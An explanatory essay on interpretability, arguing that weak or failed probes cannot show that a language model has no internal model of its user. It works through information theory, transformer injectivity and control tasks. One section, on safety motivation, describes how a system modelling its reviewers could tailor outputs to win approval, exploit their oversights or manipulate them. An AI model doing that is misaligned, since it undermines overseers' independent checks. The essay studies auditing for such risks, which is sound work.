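# Why weak or failed probes cannot certify that a network lacks a model of its user

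## User models, probes and claims of absence

A user model is information in a neural network's internal state about the particular person it is dealing with, which can shape the network's output. For example, if the wording of a question puts a chat assistant in a state that marks the person as a beginner, and that state can change the answer, the assistant has a user model, whether or not the word "beginner" appears in its replies. Researchers look for user models with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict an attribute of the user from the network's internal state. Many such probes have succeeded. A probe that fails, or barely beats guessing, is harder to interpret when someone wants to conclude from it that the network has no user model.

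### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. Each list has 5,120 numbers in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) probed this model for user attributes such as age and education. Training fixes a network's weights, which stay the same in every conversation, while the activations change with each new input. Anything the network has registered about a user during a conversation must therefore be in the activations.

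*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure formally. A network f turns an input x into an output, producing activations f_l(x) at layer l along the way. A probe g maps f_l(x) to a guess about some property z. To train g, a researcher needs inputs for which z is known, for instance 2,000 conversations, half with beginners and half with experts. The researcher runs each conversation through the network, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and adjusts the probe to fit the labels as closely as possible, leaving the network unchanged. The researcher then scores the probe, usually by accuracy, on conversations that were not used to train it. This score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the network.

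A linear probe takes only a weighted sum of the activations. For a two-way attribute it computes

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. In geometric terms the probe draws one flat boundary through the space of possible activations. A nonlinear probe, most often a multilayer perceptron (MLP), inserts one or more intermediate layers before the final sum and can draw curved or broken boundaries. The difference matters even in tiny cases. Take two activations that are each either +1 or −1, and suppose that the user is an expert whenever the two agree. No weighted sum separates experts from beginners here, while an MLP with two intermediate units separates them perfectly.

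### A model of this user and knowledge of people

*Clarify User Expertise* (2026) describes novices as needing short answers that avoid jargon and explain the basic concepts, and experts as expecting dense answers that begin with the conclusion and omit the groundwork. A network rewarded in training for answers that suit the reader can therefore do better by tracking the reader's expertise.

There is some direct evidence that networks model their users. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) wrote one set of sentences in which a speaker claims long study of a topic and another in which the speaker is just starting out. They averaged a model's activations over each set and subtracted the novice average from the expert average, which gave a direction in activation space from novice to expert. Activations lay further toward the expert end when users gave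 a profession that fitted their question than when they gave an unrelated one.

A user model in this sense is information about the present user, which is narrower than knowledge of people in general. A network trained on human writing has much general knowledge in its weights, such as the fact that students often confuse a theorem with its converse. This knowledge can shape every answer without any information about who is typing. An assistant may spell out each step for everyone because of what it learned about students, and still be in the same state whether the user is a student or a professor. To find a user model, one has to hold the question fixed, vary the person and look for a difference in the activations. Probes are suited to that comparison but are much less informative about what the weights contain.

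### Present, usable, used

"The network represents the user's expertise" can mean three things of different strength, and much confusion about failed probes comes from conflating them. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found a similar division across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science.

Information about the attribute is *present* if a reader with unlimited computing power could predict the attribute from the activations better than by guessing. It is *usable* if a stated class of readers, such as all linear probes, can extract it. It is *used* if the network's output depends on it.

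Information can be present without being usable. As *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans because the two are statistically dependent. An eavesdropper who intercepts the message without the key still learns nothing from it. Baker and colleagues give the biological example of retinal signals, which contain the identity of the object in view, since the rest of the visual system works it out from them, but a linear decoder cannot read it from those signals.

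Information can also be decodable but unused. A rat's brain may carry easily decodable detail about the texture of a maze's walls that has no effect on where the rat goes. To show that a network uses information, a researcher has to intervene. Fuentes and Mueller did so by adding their expertise direction to the activations at a middle layer of two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The reading level of the answers rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.

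A linear probe for the user's expertise tests only whether a linear function can extract that information at the point in the network where the researcher attached the probe. If the probe fails, the network's output may still depend on the user's expertise, because the later layers are nonlinear and may extract information that a weighted sum cannot.

It is rarely worth claiming that a network contains no information about its user. If a user's messages reveal expertise and the activations preserve those messages in any form, the activations contain information about that expertise, if only in the weak sense that a text file of the conversation does. To be meaningful, a claim of absence has to be about what some reader can extract from the activations or what the network does with the information.

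### Why anyone wants to show absence

The motive for certifying that a network lacks a model of its user comes from AI safety research. In the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more effort into advanced systems that work without modelling humans. Their leading example is a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city, which engineers test on invented data and whose designs they find convincing. If the system has information about transit and little about people, a design that looks good is probably good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the system has fitted it to the reviewers, so their review is no longer an independent check. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam using past papers and scores well without knowing the subject.

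They also worried about bugs. If a system goes wrong in a way its builders did not foresee, a good psychological model of them makes it much easier for the system to exploit their oversights or manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not present their case as decisive. They conceded that it is hard to get useful work from a system that does not model people, and that even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever set it. Avoiding models of people also has a safety drawback, because human oversight of a system's reasoning gives the system information about its overseers.

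Their "human models" are also a broader category than user models. A system trained on human text would count as having them even if it treated every user identically, so an audit that found no user model would address only part of their concern. That finding would still be useful, because it would mean that the system does not fit its answers to the person who has to judge them.

### The mathematics assistant

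A developer might restrict an assistant to mathematics, so that users submit problems and receive solutions and proofs. The developer would like to say that the assistant responds only to the problem and has no model of the user. This matters because an assistant can more easily produce an argument that satisfies a novice but is incorrect if it has detected that its reader is a novice.

An auditor tests the claim by checking whether the assistant represents a user as a novice or an expert. She collects equal numbers of conversations from both groups, records the activations at one layer and at the last token of the user's message, and trains a linear probe on them. On conversations held back for scoring, the probe is right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

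Whether 52% accuracy can be distinguished from the 50% expected by guessing depends on how many conversations she scored. With 1,000, chance alone moves the figure by about three points either way, so 52% is a null result. With 10,000, the margin shrinks to about one point, so 52% is a weak result, and the probe has found some information about the user's level. That information may be concentrated in a few conversations. A probe that identified the level with certainty in 4% of conversations and guessed in the rest would also score 52%.

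The score is compatible with quite different states of affairs:

- The assistant has no user model, and conversations with novices and experts leave it in states that do not differ in any way connected with expertise.
- The probe is too simple. The activations separate the two groups, but through a combination that no weighted sum picks out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give this as the standing alternative to absence whenever a probe scores low.
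- The auditor chose the wrong layer or token. Expertise may be readable at a later layer, or at the word where a user misuses a technical term, and have faded by the end of the message. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally rose with depth.
- There was too little data for the probe to find the right weights among several thousand.
- The conversations do not reveal expertise. If everyone pastes in a textbook exercise, a human expert with the full text would do no better than the probe. The result then has no bearing on a user who writes that she has never understood limits.
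- The auditor asked about the wrong attribute. The assistant may track whether this user wants a hint or a full solution, or whether he tends to accept answers without checking them. Either could correlate faintly with expertise and lift the score to 52%.

Several of these can hold at once.

A shortage of training data is harder to rule out than it looks. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a bound to calculate that about 40,000 training examples make it nearly certain that a linear probe on 4,096 activations will come within five percentage points of the best accuracy any linear probe could reach. That figure appears to rest on a counting error. For D activations, the paper counts 2³² × (D + 1) possible probes, but D + 1 weights that can each take 2³² values give (2³²)^(D + 1) combinations. With the corrected count, the same bound requires roughly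 73 million examples.

Probes often succeed with far less data than the formula requires, because it assumes a worst case that real activations seldom resemble. Chen and colleagues, for example, needed only a few thousand conversations per attribute. A researcher whose probe has succeeded can ignore the bound, since accuracy on fresh conversations already shows that the probe works. An auditor whose probe has failed needs a guarantee, but the formula cannot provide one at any sample size she could collect.

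### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

One probe that beats its baseline at one place in the network is enough to show that an attribute can be read, provided that controls rule out the possibility that the probe learned the labels by itself. A claim that the network has no model of its user must cover every attribute of the user, every way of encoding it and every probe in the relevant class. In a network of 40 layers, a conversation of 500 tokens offers 20,000 places to attach a probe, and the information may also be spread over several places at once.

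Some early work on probing treated low accuracy as evidence of absence. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes and colleagues saying that low accuracy suggests the information "is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues had been more careful a year earlier. They wrote that a property no classifier can predict is not encoded, then corrected this in the same sentence to not encoded "in a useful way". The corrected claim is about whether the information is usable, and a failed classifier can't support a stronger claim than that. Barez and colleagues now list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

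Baker and colleagues explain that a decoding experiment tests two hypotheses together, one about which information is present and one about its format, so a failure does not show which was false. In their example, a decoder may find nothing in an fMRI signal because the brain activity is too localised or too brief for the scanner to register.

An auditor can narrow her claim to what her evidence supports. With enough data, a failed probe could support the claim that no linear probe on the last token at layer 20 separates novices from experts by more than a few points. She can then broaden the claim by testing more layers, more tokens and more flexible probes, which mainly takes more computing time and labelled conversations. She cannot extend it to every attribute in the same way, because a probe needs labels, and somebody has to think of an attribute before anyone can label it. Failed probes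 for expertise, however many there are, give no direct evidence about whether the network represents its user as impatient.

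## What the mathematics says a probe score can bound

A probe score measures how well one classifier predicted an attribute, while an auditor wants to know what information the activations contain. Information theory relates the two exactly. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues derived the relation for grammatical properties of words in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), and the derivation applies unchanged to properties of users.

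### A probe score as a lower bound

Let U be the user's level, novice or expert, and let R be the activations at the place where the auditor attaches her probe. The entropy H(U) is the uncertainty about U before anyone looks at the activations:

H(U) = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u).

With equal numbers of novices and experts, H(U) is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(U|R) is the average uncertainty left for an ideal reader who sees the activations and knows the true probability p(u|r) of each level given each activation pattern r. The difference between them is the mutual information,

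I(U;R) = H(U) − H(U|R),

which measures how much information about the user is present in the activations. It is zero only if the activations and the user's level are statistically independent.

Nobody knows p(u|r), but a trained probe approximates it with q(u|r). The usual measure of the probe's quality is its cross-entropy H_q(U|R), the average of −log₂ q(u|r) over conversations, where u is each user's true level. A conversation has a value of 0.32 bits if the probe gives the true level a probability of 0.8, 1 bit if the probability is 0.5, and 3.32 bits if it is 0.1. The auditor estimates the average from conversations that she did not use to train the probe.

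To relate the two quantities, write the ideal reader's surprise in terms of the probe's:

−log₂ p(u|r) = −log₂ q(u|r) − log₂ [p(u|r) / q(u|r)].

Averaging both sides over users and activations gives

H(U|R) = H_q(U|R) − E[KL(p‖q)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones, averaged over activations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe matches the true probabilities. Subtracting both sides from H(U) gives

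I(U;R) = H(U) − H_q(U|R) + E[KL(p‖q)] ≥ H(U) − H_q(U|R).

The slack in the inequality is the probe's own error.

Suppose the auditor's probe has a cross-entropy of 0.98 bits. Since H(U) is 1 bit, the activations must contain at least 0.02 bits about the user's level. A colleague then trains a better probe on the same activations and reaches 0.30 bits, which proves that they contain at least 0.70 bits. At least 0.68 bits of the first probe's cross-entropy therefore came from the probe's own error rather than from the network.

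The first auditor could not have known this from her score. A cross-entropy of 0.98 bits is the sum of the uncertainty that remains given the activations, H(U|R), and the probe's error, and she measured only the sum. The same score could come from a perfect probe on activations that reveal almost nothing about the user's level, or from a very bad probe on activations that determine it completely. A null result, with a cross-entropy of 1 bit, shows only that the activations contain at least zero bits about the user, which is always true because information cannot be negative.

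Accuracy gives a bound of the same kind, but usually a looser one, because it ignores how confident the probe was in each case. For a balanced two-way attribute, an accuracy of α implies at least 1 − h(α) bits of information, where h(α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. An accuracy of 52% therefore implies at least about 0.0012 bits. But if the probe reached 52% by being certain and right in 4% of conversations and giving even odds in the rest, its cross-entropy would be 0.96 bits. That implies at least 0.04 bits of information, about 35 times as much.

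The inequality holds for every probe, so an auditor can try many and keep the largest lower bound, provided that she checks the best probe on fresh conversations. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always prefer the best-performing probe, however complex, though defenders of simple probes disagree. More attempts can only raise the lower bound, so even after a hundred failed probes the true value could still be anywhere from 0 bits to 1.

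### How large the slack can be

The probe's error normally can't be observed, but an experiment by Pimentel and colleagues gives a lower bound on it. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from the activations of multilingual BERT, an early language model. For comparison, they also trained probes on fastText vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations for a word almost certainly identify the word, so an ideal probe of the activations could look up the word's fastText vector and predict at least as well as any probe given only that vector.

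The trained probes did not follow this rule. In Turkish, the fastText probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe left 0.36, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data. An ideal probe of BERT's activations would have left at most 0.23 bits, so, apart from sampling error, at least 0.13 of the 0.36 bits came from the probe itself. BERT's activations showed no advantage over fastText in six of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the shortfall to limited training data.

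These probes worked well by ordinary standards, since the initial uncertainty in Turkish was about 3 bits and they removed most of it. The error would hardly matter for showing that BERT encodes parts of speech, but even a small error is a problem for a claim of absence, because the auditor is trying to rule out a small quantity.

### A ceiling from the text

Mutual information does have an upper bound, but it comes from the network's input. Let S be the text of the conversation. Once training has fixed the weights, S determines the activations. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that computing something from S cannot add information about U, so

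I(U;R) ≤ I(U;S).

If every user submits only the same textbook exercise, the right-hand side is zero. We then know, without running a probe, that the activations contain no information about who is asking.

In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues argued that when text reveals something about the user, the network discards none of that information. They assumed that BERT never produces the same activations for two different sentences. The sentence can then be recovered from its activations, so the data-processing inequality applies in both directions and I(U;R) = I(U;S). They defended the assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences, while the activations can take a continuum of values, so an exact coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely. On this reasoning, they wrote, it makes no sense to probe a sentence's activations to find out how much information they contain about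 syntax, because they contain exactly as much as the sentence does.

### Different prompts, different activations

For the decoder-only transformers behind most chat models, a later theorem replaces the assumption. In these networks, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a network is almost surely injective, meaning that, with probability one over the random choice of initial weights, no two different prompts produce the same activations at the last token.

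The proof has four steps.

1. Take two different prompts and treat the network's weights θ as the variable. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two last-token states. The network consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations, which makes h a real-analytic function, one that equals a convergent power series around every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Polynomials are a familiar case: unless a polynomial is zero everywhere, it has finitely many roots, and a number drawn at random from an interval will miss them all. To exclude the "zero everywhere" case, one choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough. If the prompts differ at the last token, weights that pass that token's own vector straight through will do. If they differ earlier, the proof sets one attention head, the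 component that brings in information from earlier tokens, to look almost entirely at the first mismatch.
3. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, there are finitely many pairs of prompts. The weights that make any pair collide therefore still have zero volume in total, and random initial weights miss them with probability one.
4. A step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights by a map that is itself real-analytic. Apart from a set of volume zero, this map stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening any region. A random starting point that avoided the collisions will therefore still avoid them after any finite number of steps.

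The theorem concerns the network's final layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (Von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to each layer separately, except any layer whose design gives some pair of different inputs the same representation regardless of the weights.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In a harder test, they selected the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each by every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma3-1B, again without a collision.

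### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof does not cover every network. A network can be deliberately built to have a collision, for instance by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same vector. The proof also excludes networks whose activation functions have a sharp corner, such as the once-standard ReLU, because those functions are not real-analytic. This second exclusion matters little for current practice, since all 18 open models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use smooth functions.

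Rounding is a more serious exception. The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers, but computers store them with finitely many bits. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead and found none. Common training practices, such as clipping large updates or computing them at low precision, also break the assumptions of the proof's fourth step. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect injectivity in a deployed model, but the direct evidence comes from the collision searches.

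A few collisions between prompts would not be enough to support a claim of absence. For I(U;R) to be zero, novices and experts would have to produce every activation pattern equally often. The network would therefore have to map their prompts to the same patterns on a large scale and in just the right proportions.

If people's writing contains any information about their level, the network's activations contain it too. The claim that the network contains no information about the user is then false in Shannon's sense of mutual information. The theorem also covers random initial weights, so an untrained transformer keeps its users' prompts distinct too, though nobody would credit it with a model of its users. Mutual information therefore cannot help the auditor show that a network has a user model or that it lacks one, because it is positive in both cases.

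Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing." This holds only for information that the prompt contained.

### Recovering the text in practice

Injectivity guarantees that some function maps the activations back to the prompt, but that function might be impossibly hard to compute. How hard it is depends on what information is available. Nikolaou and colleagues present an algorithm, SIPIT, that takes the activations at every token of one layer and reconstructs the prompt from left to right. At each position, it runs the network on the tokens recovered so far plus each candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate whose activations match. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, the algorithm recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

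An auditor could therefore detect expertise by reconstructing the conversation from the activations and giving it to a good judge of mathematical ability. If people's messages reveal their level, this method would succeed on activations where her linear probe scored 52%. It would also succeed on an untrained network, so its success would not be evidence of a user model.

According to the theorem, the last token's activations alone identify the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering it to future work. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze each language model and trained a separate decoder to rebuild the input from the last token's final activations. With inputs of 512 tokens, the decoders recovered 5.3% of the tokens from a Llama model with one billion parameters and 5.6% from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. With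 inputs of 16 tokens, they recovered about 35%.

A control in the same paper shows that the method can succeed on suitable activations. At a length of 512, the decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens from a small transformer trained to reproduce its input. It recovered 5.0% from a transformer of the same size trained to predict the next token, hardly more than the 4.7% from an untrained one.

Badger concludes that language model embeddings contain relatively little information about the input. This holds as a claim about what a decoder can extract with limited effort, because the paper counts a model as invertible in practice only if someone can find the inverse within a fixed computing budget of roughly 96 hours on one graphics processor. In Shannon's sense, the claim would infer absence from a failed probe, which Badger's own discussion rules out by noting that language models are invertible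 on any finite dataset. Attributes of the user also need not be as hard to extract as the input text. A decoder has to recover hundreds of exact words, while a probe for expertise needs one bit, which the network may have made easy to read even where the wording is almost impossible to recover.

### Usable information

A claim of absence limited to a stated class of readers needs a measure of what that class can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* provides one by redefining entropy for a restricted class of predictors, written V. The class might contain all linear probes, or all MLPs of a certain size. Its members may use the activations or ignore them. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest cross-entropy that any member can approach when it sees the activations:

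H_V(U|R) = inf E[−log₂ f[R](U)], taken over all predictors f in V.

H_V(U|∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing and have to rely on the overall frequencies of novices and experts. V-information, or usable information, is the improvement that the activations bring:

I_V(R→U) = H_V(U|∅) − H_V(U|R).

V-information is never negative, because a predictor in V can always ignore its input. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals the mutual information. Enlarging V cannot lower V-information if every class being compared can match the overall label frequencies, because the larger class still contains all the old predictors.

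The earlier example of an encrypted message shows how much V-information depends on the class of functions. Suppose the message states whether its sender is a novice or an expert, and the cipher is RSA, a standard public-key system. The V-information is then one bit for the class of all functions, practically zero for ordinary language-processing functions, and one bit again if the class also includes decryption with the right key.

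Decryption also shows how usable information differs from Shannon information. Under the data-processing inequality, decrypting a message cannot increase its mutual information with anything. But it increases what a reader without the key can use, so computation can create usable information. The layers of a neural network can do this too. As a conversation passes through them, the total information about the user can only stay the same or fall, while the part that a linear probe can use may rise. A linear probe's failure at layer 10 therefore sets no upper bound on how well a linear probe would do at layer 20.

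### An attribute that a linear probe cannot use

A code that depends on whether two activations agree has the same effect as the cipher in the encryption example, and here we can calculate exactly what each reader gains. Suppose an assistant receives only algebra and geometry questions, in equal numbers, and experts ask half of each. One activation, b, is 0 for algebra and 1 for geometry. Another, a, is 1 for experts and 0 for novices in algebra, but 0 for experts and 1 for novices in geometry. The user is then an expert exactly when a and b differ. This function is called exclusive-or, written a XOR b.

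A linear probe gives each user a score z = w₁a + w₂b + c, and turns it into a probability. The four equally common cases get these scores:

- novice in algebra (a = 0, b = 0): c
- expert in algebra (a = 1, b = 0): w₁ + c
- expert in geometry (a = 0, b = 1): w₂ + c
- novice in geometry (a = 1, b = 1): w₁ + w₂ + c

The two expert scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the two novice scores. Whatever the weights, experts and novices have the same average score m. The cost of a score is a convex function of it, which means that spreading scores around their average never lowers the average cost. The cross-entropy is therefore at least

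½ log₂(1 + e^−m) + ½ log₂(1 + e^m),

and this is never below 1 bit. The probe reaches 1 bit by giving every user a probability of 50%. Its usable information is exactly zero, although a and b together settle the matter.

A small nonlinear probe can recover the attribute perfectly. It needs two hidden units, which compute h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). Then h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 for both kinds of expert and 0 for both kinds of novice. By subtracting 1/2 from this output and scaling up the result, the probe can bring its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero.

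Even a small change to the linear probe alters the result. Suppose the auditor takes the weighted sum a + b, checks only whether it exceeds 0.5, and then measures how often each answer goes with an expert. Users below the threshold are always novices, and two-thirds of those above it are experts. This modified probe classifies 75% of users correctly and gains 0.31 bits. The ordinary linear probe could draw the same boundary, but it would have to give its highest score to the novices in geometry, and the penalty for those confident mistakes cancels the gain.

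| Reader | Lowest cross-entropy (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of a alone | 1 | 0 |
| Linear probe on a and b | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum of a and b, threshold, then a table of frequencies | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| MLP with two intermediate units on a and b | 0 | 1 |
| Any function of a and b | 0 | 1 |

The first row of the table concerns where the reader looks. Each of a and b is 1 equally often for experts and novices, so even a reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing about the user from either one alone. The one-time pad in cryptography uses the same construction, with b as the key and a as the encrypted message. A probe attached where only a is available will correctly find no information about the user, but the network may still combine a with b later.

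An auditor could detect this particular encoding by training one linear probe on algebra and another on geometry, and each would classify perfectly. But she would have to suspect that the encoding depended on the topic. Trained networks do encode some attributes nonlinearly, so the example is relevant to real networks.

The problem also affects comparisons between networks. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, show that two representations can differ under a restricted class of predictors but be identical under a more expressive one. Suppose a developer retrains an assistant to remove its user model, and a linear probe that worked before now fails. The retraining may have removed the information, or only moved it into a form that linear probes cannot use.

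### Separating the sources of failure

With V-entropy one can split a probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

H_q(U|R) = H(U|R) + [H_V(U|R) − H(U|R)] + [H_q(U|R) − H_V(U|R)].

The first part is the uncertainty that no reader can remove. The first bracket is the loss added by restricting the reader to the class V. The second bracket is the amount by which this probe falls short of the best one in V, because of too little data or poor training. In the XOR example, the three parts are 0, 1 and 0 bits for a well-trained linear probe. If the activations were unrelated to the user's level, they would be 1, 0 and 0 bits. The auditor measures a total of 1 bit in both cases.

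More data shrinks the second bracket but does not change the first. For a class of limited complexity, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proves that the V-information estimated from a sample approaches the true value at a known rate, and it bounds the error in both directions. A failed probe can therefore support the claim that probes in its class cannot extract the information, but never the claim that mutual information is absent.

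V-information describes the best reader in the class, but an auditor with 2,000 conversations may have too little data to find that reader. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, offer a measure that also depends on the amount of data. They criticize the 2020 result for using Shannon's quantities, which assume a reader who already knows the true probabilities. In their framework, the reader starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N labelled examples, and then predicts new cases. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction in this reader's cross-entropy when it sees the activations.

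The quantity behaves like results from real probes. It can be negative, because a reader with few examples and thousands of activations may fit accidental patterns and predict worse than if it had ignored the activations. Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values with BERT when training data were very scarce. Under technical conditions, the measure converges on the V-information of the reader's class as N grows. If the class includes the true probabilities, this limit is the mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell recommend plotting the measure against N. A curve that is still rising at the last data point means that the probe had not yet reached the limit of its class, which a single score of 52% would not show.

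The network's later layers are nonlinear and were trained on far more text than any auditor will label. If the auditor wants her result to be evidence about whether the network uses the user's level, the class V should be at least as capable as the layers that follow her probe. Linear probes in the middle of a deep network are much less capable than those layers.

### Probes that merge different activations

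The same asymmetry appears without probabilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes every observer by grouping the inputs it cannot tell apart. Anything the observer computes must be the same for all inputs in a group. For a probe p that reads a network's activations φ(s) for an input s, it follows that if p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, then φ(s₁) and φ(s₂) differ. The reverse fails when the probe gives the same reading for two different activation patterns, so we cannot tell from identical readings whether the network separates the two inputs.

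The first half holds simply because a function cannot return two values for one argument. The corollary is useful because it shows how many different activation patterns an ordinary probe maps to the same value. A linear probe on 5,120 activations reduces them to a single number. Any change to the activations at right angles to the probe's weight vector leaves that number unchanged, so the probe cannot detect changes in 5,119 of 5,120 independent directions. It gives the same output for two users whose activations differ only in those directions.

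Mahran concludes that a probe can certify the absence of a distinction only if it loses no information from the representation it reads. By the injectivity theorem, such a probe would detect a difference between any two prompts that were not word for word the same, even two from the same novice. The auditor therefore cannot certify absence by comparing pairs of prompts. To test whether the activations differ in a way related to expertise, she needs a probe that ignores most differences between prompts, and its failure shows only that the difference she was looking for is not among those it can detect.

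## Control tasks and baselines

A probe's score means little without a comparison. The auditor of the mathematics assistant compared the probe's 52% with the 50% expected from guessing. Much research on language models uses stricter comparisons, because a probe can beat guessing for reasons unrelated to anything the network has computed. These comparisons are meant to keep people from overinterpreting a successful probe, but some of them mislead when a probe has failed.

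### How a control task works

The language model ELMo computes activations for every word in a sentence. If an MLP probe predicts each word's part of speech from these activations with 97% accuracy, the activations may encode the sentence's grammar, or they may only identify the word, and the probe has learned from its training labels that "dog" is usually a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by this kind of memorisation.

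Their control task keeps the sentences and activations but replaces the labels. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. No grammatical rule connects the words with their new tags, so a probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A highly selective probe predicts the real labels well even though it is bad at memorising arbitrary ones.

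A control task for user attributes must assign random labels to something that recurs across conversations, as words recur across sentences. If the auditor flipped a coin for each conversation, every probe would score about 50% on new conversations. She could instead flip a coin for each textbook exercise and give the same label to every conversation about it. A probe would then score well on the control task if it could identify exercises and memorise their labels. Such a probe might also score well on the real task if experts and novices in her data tended to submit different exercises, even if the activations encoded nothing else about the user.

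### Linear and multilayer probes compared

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer, using about 40,000 sentences. Besides parts of speech, they tested dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. For the control version, they randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. The MLPs in the table have one hidden layer, with 1,000 units by default.

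| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP reduced to 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP with a penalty on large weights | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

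On part-of-speech tagging, the default MLP probe beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points but memorises random tags far better. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. Control tasks are best suited to cases like this, where a researcher might credit the network with something the probe may have learned by itself.

### Selectivity and false negatives

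Hewitt and Liang recommend probes that combine high accuracy with high selectivity. They made their MLPs more selective by shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences, all of which weaken the probe. Shrinking the hidden layer barely reduced the MLP's accuracy on parts of speech. On dependency edges, the weight penalty lowered the MLP's accuracy by 1.8 points, and the most accurate probe with default settings was an unselective MLP with two hidden layers, at 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, and that a researcher might therefore prefer an MLP.

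They could see how much accuracy they gave up for selectivity because they had the higher scores for comparison. An auditor whose probe scored 52% has no higher score to compare it with, so she can't tell what a stronger probe would have found. If she chose a linear probe for its selectivity, she would miss any attribute that the network encodes as an exclusive-or.

Low selectivity does not show that information is absent either. The default MLP found the right word in 92.3% of cases with a selectivity of −0.7, while the bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 on the same activations. A probe that memorises well enough will have a selectivity close to zero even for an attribute that the network encodes clearly.

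A high control score can make a probe's failure somewhat more informative. Suppose the auditor's probe scores 52% on expertise. If it scores 50% on the control task, its selectivity is 2, and her whole procedure may be faulty. If it scores 85% on the control task, its selectivity is −33, but she knows that this probe, with this amount of data, can extract detailed information from these activations. Its failure on expertise is still limited evidence, because exercises may be much easier to recognise than expertise.

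### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel and colleagues prefer the best-performing probe, which conflicts with choosing probes for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reply that this is a false choice in information-theoretic terms, because no probe can learn to predict an attribute from activations that contain no information about it.

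Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one tag everywhere. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's training tag, or the most common tag if the word is unknown. Choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly. They see no reason to penalise memorisation when so much of knowing a language is remembering words.

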